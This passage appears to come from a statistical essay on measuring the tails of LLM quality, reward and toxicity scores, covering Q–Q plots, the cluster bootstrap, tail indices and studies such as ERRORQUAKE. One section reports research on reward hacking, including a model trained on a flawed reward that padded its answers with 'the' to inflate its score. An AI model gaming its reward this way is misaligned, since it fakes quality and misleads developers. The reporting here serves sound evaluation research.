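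The heavy tail reflects the outputs that users will receive if they send both kinds of prompt in equal numbers. But the model does not have a general tendency towards extreme failures. Almost every score below −2.7 comes from the second kind of prompt, so a team should look there for the cause.

Differences in mean can have the opposite effect. If both kinds of prompt have a variance of 0.36 and their means are −0.8 and 0.8, the pooled variance is again 1, but the excess kurtosis is −0.82, so the pool has lighter tails than a normal distribution. Such differences in difficulty could hide a heavy tail on individual prompts.

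A change of model during the study can produce the same patterns. If the variance rises from 0.25 to 1.75 halfway through data collection, the pooled plot is exactly the one above. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that providers sometimes update models without notice and recommends recording the version and date of every query. Plotting the scores in the order they were collected may reveal a change that the Q–Q plot cannot show, because sorting discards that order.

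The mix of users also affects how often extreme scores occur. If 10% of real requests are high-variance, rather than half as in the pool, scores below −2.7 will be about one-fifth as common. Test prompts can also differ considerably from real ones. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests and found that benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the requests. The requests came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

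### Sampling and resampling by prompt

The simplest remedy for dependence is to generate one output per prompt. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that this can work well, using data from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Users there rarely repeat a prompt, and correcting for clusters changed the standard errors by less than 0.1% for nearly every pair of models. The prompts still need to be unrelated, because ten rewordings of one question are almost as redundant as ten outputs for it.

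With only one output per prompt, a team cannot tell whether a bad result is rare for that prompt or happens every time. It can find out by generating more outputs for the worst prompts, but it should keep those outputs off the main plot because it chose those prompts for their bad results.

If a team already has several outputs per prompt, averaging them restores independence between points. Miller recommends this for estimating a mean score, but it is a poor way to find rare failures, because a plot of averages shows which prompts are hard but hides occasional failures on the others. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, one output that falls 6 points lower reduces its prompt's average of ten outputs by only 0.6, which would not stand out because such averages have a standard deviation of 0.74.

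Resampling whole prompts, known as the cluster bootstrap, keeps every output:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 in the sample, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the outputs for each prompt drawn, and include them again each time the prompt repeats.
3. Redraw the Q–Q curve.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and mark the range that contains 95% of the curves at each quantile.

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), researchers tested models on long lists of instructions, with 15 test items sharing each list. An ordinary test on 1,200 pairs of results overstated the evidence. When they resampled whole lists 3,000 times, two improvements from rewriting the instructions remained significant, but an apparent harm did not (p = 0.49).

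The cluster bootstrap provides little information if all the failures come from one prompt. About 37% of the resamples omit that prompt and so contain no failures, while others include it two or three times. The resulting band is appropriately very wide.

Clustered standard errors are also unreliable here. If 100 prompts produce ten outputs each and the only ten failures come from one prompt, the estimated failure rate is 1%, with a clustered standard error of about 1%. The usual 95% interval runs from about −1% to 3%, although a failure rate cannot be negative. Most standard errors rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent values is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals based on the CLT can be unreliable even when the questions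 are independent. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

In simulations of clustered questions by Bowyer and colleagues, ordinary intervals, clustered intervals and the bootstrap all fell short of their stated coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster was reliable at every sample size. That model had an advantage because the data were simulated from it, but Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as CLT-based ones even when the assumptions about performance were wrong. The study measured accuracy on right-or-wrong questions, so the intervals would need adapting for quantiles of quality scores.

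Simulation is another way to draw a band. *Global simulation envelopes for diagnostic plots in regression models* (2022) describes a method that fits a model, then repeatedly simulates new data from it, refits the model, and redraws the plot. Weine and colleagues suggest using simulation to extend their own bands to dependent normal data. For quality scores, a team could simulate an average for each prompt and then ten outputs around it. The band would be only as accurate as this model, and if the model assumes normal prompt averages, a prompt that always fails will have almost no probability under it.

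Decoy plots for a line-up also need to keep the clusters intact, and shuffling labels across all the texts breaks them up. If people and the model answered the same prompts, the team can shuffle the labels within each prompt. *Who Gets Named* used 20,000 shuffles of this kind to compare models. Such a test can show that the model does worse than people on these prompts, but not that it would on others.

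### Separate plots, paired differences and standardised scores

Drawing one Q–Q plot per prompt solves both problems, since repeated outputs for a fixed prompt and model are i.i.d. This requires a much larger sample, because every prompt needs the 299 outputs it takes to catch a one-in-100 failure, or 29,900 for 100 prompts. Even if nothing is wrong, about five of the 100 plots would have points outside a simultaneous 95% band.

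When people and the model answer the same prompts, a team can subtract the human score from the model score for each prompt and draw a normal Q–Q plot of the differences. This removes the effect of prompt difficulty that the two scores share. If the two sets have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the average difference. Miller recommends paired differences for comparing models, with clustered standard errors if the questions come in groups.

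Paired differences compare the model with a person on each prompt, while the two-sample plot compares their overall distributions of scores. Suppose the model scores 30 on one prompt and 70 on another, while a person scores 70 and 30. Both points in the two-sample plot fall on the diagonal because the two sets of scores are the same, but the paired differences are −40 and 40. A team that wants to replace people on particular tasks would care about the −40, while one concerned with whether bad work will become more common overall should look at the two-sample plot. A low difference can also mean that the human text was exceptionally good, so the team should check the original scores.

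Standardising within prompts subtracts each prompt's average from its scores and divides by their standard deviation. With enough outputs per prompt, this would straighten the Q–Q plot of a heavy-tailed pool of two normal distributions, but it can also erase the failures the team is looking for. If all ten outputs for a prompt fail, their average is low, and after standardising they look like any other ten outputs.

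Standardizing by the model's own scores on a prompt also hides how severe a single failure among ten outputs is. The failure lowers the average and raises the standard deviation, and no value in a sample of m can be more than (m − 1)/√m sample standard deviations from the mean. For ten outputs the limit is 2.85. A failure 6 points below the rest and one 600 points below therefore both end up close to −2.85, where a normal sample of 1,000 would already be expected to have a few points. Subtracting the average human score on the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation of the human scores keeps both kinds of failure visible if there are enough human texts to estimate the two figures.

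## Studies of tail shape in model scores

Researchers first measured the tails of model scores to predict the effects of training. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. This score, called the reward, equals the answer's true quality plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error has a heavy upper tail, training can push the reward up indefinitely without improving quality.

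### Why heavy-tailed errors matter in training

Developers usually penalise the trained model for moving away from the original one, so that it cannot easily exploit errors in the reward. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the output probabilities have changed. If training raises a rare group of outputs from probability q to a larger but still small probability P, the divergence is roughly P · ln(P/q).

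Suppose most rewards are near zero and training raises the share of rewards above 1,000 to one in a thousand. The average reward then rises by at least 1. How much training must change the model to achieve this depends on how rare such rewards were before.

| Upper tail of the original rewards | Original probability of a reward above 1,000 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/x³ | One in a billion | 0.013 |
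| Exponential, mean 1 | e^(−1,000) | About 1 |
| Standard normal | About e^(−500,000) | About 500 |

In the first row, concentrating on even higher rewards would bring the penalty closer to zero, so it offers little protection. If those rewards come from errors, quality need not rise at all. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a weak enough penalty lets quality rise without limit.

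They also trained a small model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The model ended up filling its answers with "the", and its reward passed a billion.

### The tail index and how to estimate it

Kwa and colleagues call a tail heavy if it decays more slowly than any exponential. The tail index, ξ, measures how heavy it is. When ξ is positive, the probability of exceeding a large value x falls roughly as x^(−1/ξ). For example, the tail of the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom falls roughly as 1/x³, so its index is 1/3. The exponential and normal distributions both have an index of 0. A negative index means the distribution has an upper limit, and the uniform distribution has an index of −1.

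An exponential Q–Q plot shows the difference more clearly than a normal one. It plots the sorted values against exponential quantiles, −ln(1 − p), so exponential data fall on a straight line. A normal upper tail bends below the line, and a tail with a positive index keeps getting steeper.

The Hill estimator turns the k largest values into an estimate of ξ. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next-largest value:

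ξ ≈ (1/k) · Σ ln(x(n−i+1) / x(n−k)), for i from 1 to k

The estimate is positive for any set of distinct positive values, even if the distribution has a light tail. Analysts therefore plot it for many values of k and look for a stretch where it is roughly constant. The estimate also depends on where zero lies on the scale. If the three largest rewards are 6, 5 and 4 and the next is 3, the estimate is 0.50, but adding 10 to every reward lowers it to 0.14. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, which determine only differences in reward, so their zero is arbitrary. A shift has less effect far out in a heavy tail, but few samples lie that far out.

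### Random text and ordinary answers

Kwa and colleagues applied all three methods to Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. They first gave it 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The rewards had a slight right skew and a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 for the highest values, which would match a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, but it fluctuated when lower values were included. The exponential plot had one outlier and was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The researchers considered the result ambiguous.

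They then scored 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat had written, each starting from five random tokens. These rewards looked roughly normal with a left skew, the exponential plot bent downwards, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. Such texts are closer to what a model produces in training, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that the reward was probably light-tailed on the texts that matter for training. They measured only the rewards, not the errors, but a reward that is the sum of quality and error would be unusual if it were light-tailed while the error was heavy-tailed.

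Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same KL divergence, the model could raise the reward far more by giving only the highest-scoring 1 in about 630,000 of its ordinary answers. A stronger search might find worse errors.

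*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. The researchers had to use artificial heavy-tailed rewards in their experiments, and they displayed these rewards on normal Q–Q plots.

The kind of text being scored affects the shape of the score distribution. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every possible single-token answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever. The scores were right-skewed for every reward model tested, because most tokens are poor answers and a few are good.

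This research concerns the upper tail, where a model in training might exploit errors. Quality failures lie in the lower tail, so the left skew of the Llama texts is more relevant to a team studying failures than the light upper tail.

### Lower tails in rewards for ordinary answers

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, drew normal Q–Q plots of the reward scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the answers, and a reward model with 70 billion parameters scored them. The researchers chose the prompts without looking at the rewards. All four distributions were left-skewed, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. With this many answers, the standard error of skewness for normal data is only about 0.03, so even the weakest skew is too large to be explained by chance.

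The most skewed prompt, which asked for motivational story topics, also had an excess kurtosis of 1.19. The Cornish–Fisher approximation, which adjusts normal quantiles for skewness and kurtosis, puts this prompt's 1st percentile about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean and its 99th about 1.8 above. In a normal distribution, both would be 2.3 away. By the reward model's scores, the poor answers were therefore further from the average than the good ones.

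Other studies found similar patterns, though not for every prompt or reward model. In *BEACON* (2025), rewards for most questions were roughly bell-shaped, but for some questions a few answers scored far below the rest. *AdaBoN* (2025) compared three reward models on answers from the same language model. Rewards from one of them, Armo, were left-skewed for most prompts, and much more strongly than rewards from the other two, so a long lower tail can come partly from the reward model.

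*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) describes rewards that form two clusters instead of one long tail. Its histograms show the rewards for 1,024 answers to each of nine school mathematics problems, and a mixture of two normal distributions fits them well. The researchers suspect that the two clusters arise because the reward model is trained to separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

Wrong answers could produce both the clusters and the skew. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem–model pairs. Correct answers had higher average rewards, but wrong answers often varied more. Suppose 70% of answers are correct, with a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and 30% are wrong, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The pooled rewards then have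 a skewness of −0.38, within the range that Aouad and colleagues found, even though each group is normal.

The same spread can cause trouble at the upper end. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With normal rewards, Yano and colleagues estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one when N reaches about

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

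where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations for correct and wrong answers. In the example this is about 23. Beyond that point, generating more answers tends to make the system choose wrong ones, even though both tails have an index of 0.

This does not contradict the theorem about light-tailed errors, which assumes that the error is independent of quality. That assumption fails if the error varies more for wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues suggested this kind of dependence to explain why optimising even a light-tailed reward can harm quality.

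### When a normal model predicts well

Aouad and colleagues derived an accurate law by assuming that rewards are normally distributed, even though the rewards were skewed. The law predicts how much a model can gain from a reward model trained on M comparisons between answers. The best of n normal values lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean, so the gain should grow as √(ln M) when the penalty for changing the model is not the main limit.

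The researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used each one to select answers. A curve of this form had an R² of 97–99% with noise-free labels and 95–96% with noisy ones.

The good fit gives almost no information about the lower tail, because selecting the best answers discards the worst ones. If the worst 1% of answers became far worse, the best of several thousand would hardly change.

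The fit is also weak evidence that the upper tail is normal. The largest of n exponential values grows as ln n, so the same argument with exponential rewards would predict growth as ln M. For the smallest reward model without noise, R² was 0.992 for √(ln M) and 0.990 for ln M. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better. The data can hardly distinguish the two functions because √(ln M) is almost linear in ln M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The advantage of √(ln M) was clearer for the larger reward models without noise.

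Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined the upper tail of the reward distribution. They had a small Llama model complete two partly written answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times each. On normal Q–Q plots of all the rewards, R² was 0.985 and 0.971. When they fitted a truncated normal distribution to the top 20% alone, R² rose to 0.996 and 0.999.

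R² tends to be high on a Q–Q plot because sorting makes both sets of values rise together. Even uniform data, which have no tails, give an R² of about 0.95 on a normal Q–Q plot. The improvement in the fit is therefore more informative than the high R² itself. That improvement supports treating the top fifth of these rewards as normal even when the rest of the distribution is skewed, but it does not justify the same assumption for the bottom fifth.

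### Error severity in ERRORQUAKE

Wang studied bad answers directly, by asking 21 open-weight models 10,000 factual questions. Judge models scored each answer from 0 for correct to 4 for a major fabrication, in steps of 0.5, so the bad tail is the upper one. Wang borrowed a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀ N(m) = a − b · m

Here N(m) is the number of errors of severity at least m, and a smaller slope b means that severe errors are more common relative to mild ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, the two models mentioned earlier with the same error rate of 0.586, had slopes of 0.655 and 1.122. Each extra point of severity therefore makes errors about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral.

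The formula describes an exponential tail, so b is not a tail index. Every exponential tail has an index of 0, whatever its slope. The two tails would therefore differ in scale rather than shape, and a two-sample Q–Q plot of them would be a straight line, with a slope of about 1.7 if DeepSeek's severities were on the vertical axis.

Wang estimated b only from errors above a cut-off, and chose the cut-off separately for each model to get the best exponential fit. In the full results, the fit starts at 0.5 for DeepSeek and at 2.5 for Ministral. The first fit therefore describes all of DeepSeek's errors, and the second only Ministral's most severe ones. Wang's estimator is

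b = 0.434 / (average severity above the cut-off − cut-off + 0.25)

and the published counts make it possible to recalculate both slopes with the same cut-off.

| Cut-off | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |

The slopes are almost equal at the first two cut-offs. At 2.5 they differ by 0.19, but only about 44 DeepSeek errors and 73 Ministral errors are that severe, so the standard error of the difference is also about 0.19. Both models also made about 4,260 errors of severity 3 or more per million answers. The study's main example is therefore a poor illustration of its claim.

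The broader claim has better support. Wang found 85 pairs of models with similar error rates whose 95% intervals for b did not overlap when the scores came from people's ratings, and 31 when they came from judge models. When all models shared one cut-off, there were still 22 to 38 such pairs at cut-offs from 1.5 to 2.5, but only 2 at 3.0.

Error counts also support the claim, without relying on slopes. Gemma-3-4B and EuroLLM-9B had similar error rates (0.387 and 0.344), but Gemma made 62,742 errors of severity 3 or more per million answers, compared with 17,766 for EuroLLM.

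### Failed checks on the severity slopes

Wang set criteria for several checks in advance and reported the failures. One check merged the nine severity levels into fewer and required the new ranking of models by slope to have a correlation above 0.85 with the original. The correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five, so a team that rates outputs from 1 to 5 could not expect to recover the same ranking. Correcting for judges that rated errors too severely gave a correlation of 0.847, which narrowly failed.

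Changing the cut-off reversed one finding. Among 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, larger models had smaller slopes when each model had its own cut-off (correlation −0.56). With the same cut-off for every model, the correlation was positive: +0.84 at 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5. People's ratings of 11 models gave a stronger negative correlation, −0.86, but Wang published the cut-off comparison only for the judges' scores.

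Wang considers both patterns real and suggests that larger models make fewer small slips, but that more of their remaining errors are severe. If so, the slopes from separate cut-offs describe the upper tail, and those from common cut-offs describe the bulk of the errors. But the two smallest slopes, for Gemma-2-27B and Seed-OSS-36B, are identical to those models' slopes from a cut-off of 0.5, so they describe the bulk too. The slopes for several small models come from much higher cut-offs, so the negative correlation partly compares different parts of the distribution.

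The slopes were also poor predictors. Wang fitted them to errors on easy questions and used them to forecast the number of severe errors on hard ones. Only 4 of the 21 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual number, and the other 17 were too low. The slopes were similar on easy and hard questions, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

### A tail index that disappeared

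Zhou tested whether the tail index could distinguish models that look alike on simpler measures. Four open-weight models each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text. The Detoxify classifier scored the toxicity of every completion from 0 to 1, so the worst outputs are again in the upper tail. Each model completed each prompt only once, which avoids the problem of repeated outputs for the same prompt.

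Zhou fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the scores above a high cut-off. If y is the amount by which a score exceeds the cut-off, the share of these scores with an excess greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale. At ξ = 0 this becomes an exponential distribution. Unlike the Hill estimator, the method can give a negative index, and adding a constant to every score and to the cut-off does not change the result.

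The first trial used 2,000 prompts and compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version that had random noise in its input. The estimated index was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the noisy version, a difference of 0.28. A goodness-of-fit test rejected neither fit. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

The approximate standard error of an estimated index is (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of scores above the cut-off. The trial's cut-off, the 95th percentile, left only 100 scores in each group, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 between indices near zero, a study needs about 1,570 scores above the cut-off in each group, which takes 31,400 outputs from each model at the same cut-off.

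The high indices remained unreliable even with the larger sample. The fit failed for three of the four models until Zhou applied the logit transform, which spreads out scores near 0 and 1.

| Model | Index of raw scores, top 5% | Index after logit transform, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.21 | −0.18 |

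The true tail index of a score with a maximum of 1 cannot be positive, because the tail must end. But most toxicity scores were close to zero, and a small score is almost equal to its odds, s/(1 − s). If the logits have an exponential tail with a mean of 1, the odds have a power-law tail with an index of 1. The scores can therefore look heavy-tailed until they approach 1. For Mistral-Nemo, moving the cut-off from the top 5% to the top 1% changed the estimated index of the raw scores from 1.21 to −1.01. Of its top 1% of scores, 14% were above 0.9. On Zhou's Q–Q plot against the fitted distribution, these scores cluster below the diagonal, while the logits follow it closely.

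Zhou describes the light tail of the logits as the true tail. The generalized Pareto distribution fits the logits better, but the shape of the tail depends on the scale, as it does with quality scores.

### Moving the cut-off

Zhou then compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five cut-offs, from the 95th to the 99th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had clearly different indices, with a gap of 0.139 and 95% intervals that did not overlap. No pair met the criteria at the other four cut-offs.

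A threshold-stability check is meant to catch such results. The analyst estimates the index at several nearby cut-offs and accepts it only if it stays roughly constant. Zhou required it to change by less than 0.05 when the cut-off moved two percentage points in either direction. Qwen's index failed this check. It was 0.008 at the 97th percentile, the only positive value in a wider scan in which the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168. An analyst who had tried only the 97th percentile could have published the difference without knowing that it depended on the cut-off.

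Zhou's negative result is also limited. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar enough average scores and tail values at risk for a fair test of whether the index adds information. At the 99th percentile, their indices differed by 0.095, just below the minimum difference of 0.10 that Zhou had set. The 99th-percentile cut-off leaves 300 scores per model, fewer than Zhou's minimum of 500. A sample of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

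Results from a second scorer, which measured how improbable each completion was under a language model, were inconclusive because the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit the upper tail of any model's scores. The most improbable completions included computer code, website boilerplate and stray end markers, so the tail mixed several kinds of text and a single tail index could not describe it.

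### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Zhou disagree less than they first appear to. Wang measured how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe, while Zhou measured whether the tail is heavier than exponential. Models can differ in how quickly errors become rarer and still have the same tail index. The two studies also used different scores, and a model that invents court cases doesn't necessarily write offensive text.

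Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B appear in both studies. Their indices were similar in Zhou's results, at −0.06 and −0.10. In Wang's, the smaller model made fewer errors overall but about five times as many of severity 3 or more. The slopes don't show this difference when each model has its own cut-off, as in Wang's analysis (1.05 for the smaller model and 1.00 for the larger), but they do with a common cut-off of 1.5 (0.47 and 0.74). Separate cut-offs had the opposite effect on DeepSeek and Ministral, creating a difference between them. Part of the difference between the Llama models may come from the scoring, because Wang's second judge often failed to score small models' answers.

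The DeepSeek slope would have failed Zhou's stability check, because it rises from 0.81 to 1.19 and then falls to 0.93 as the cut-off increases from 1.5 to 2.5. On a scale with nine levels, each step in the cut-off changes the estimate a great deal. A team that wants a single number for the tail could instead count the outputs beyond a fixed severity, or use the tail value at risk, which Zhou recommends reporting alongside the mean and the index. Both require choosing a level, but neither assumes a particular tail shape. A Q–Q plot of all the scores needs no cut-off and would show whether a difference extends through the whole tail or appears at only one point.

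Neither study compared its models with people. A team using Zhou's method with the top 5% of scores would need about 31,400 human texts and as many model outputs to detect a difference of 0.1 between the model's tail index and the human one.
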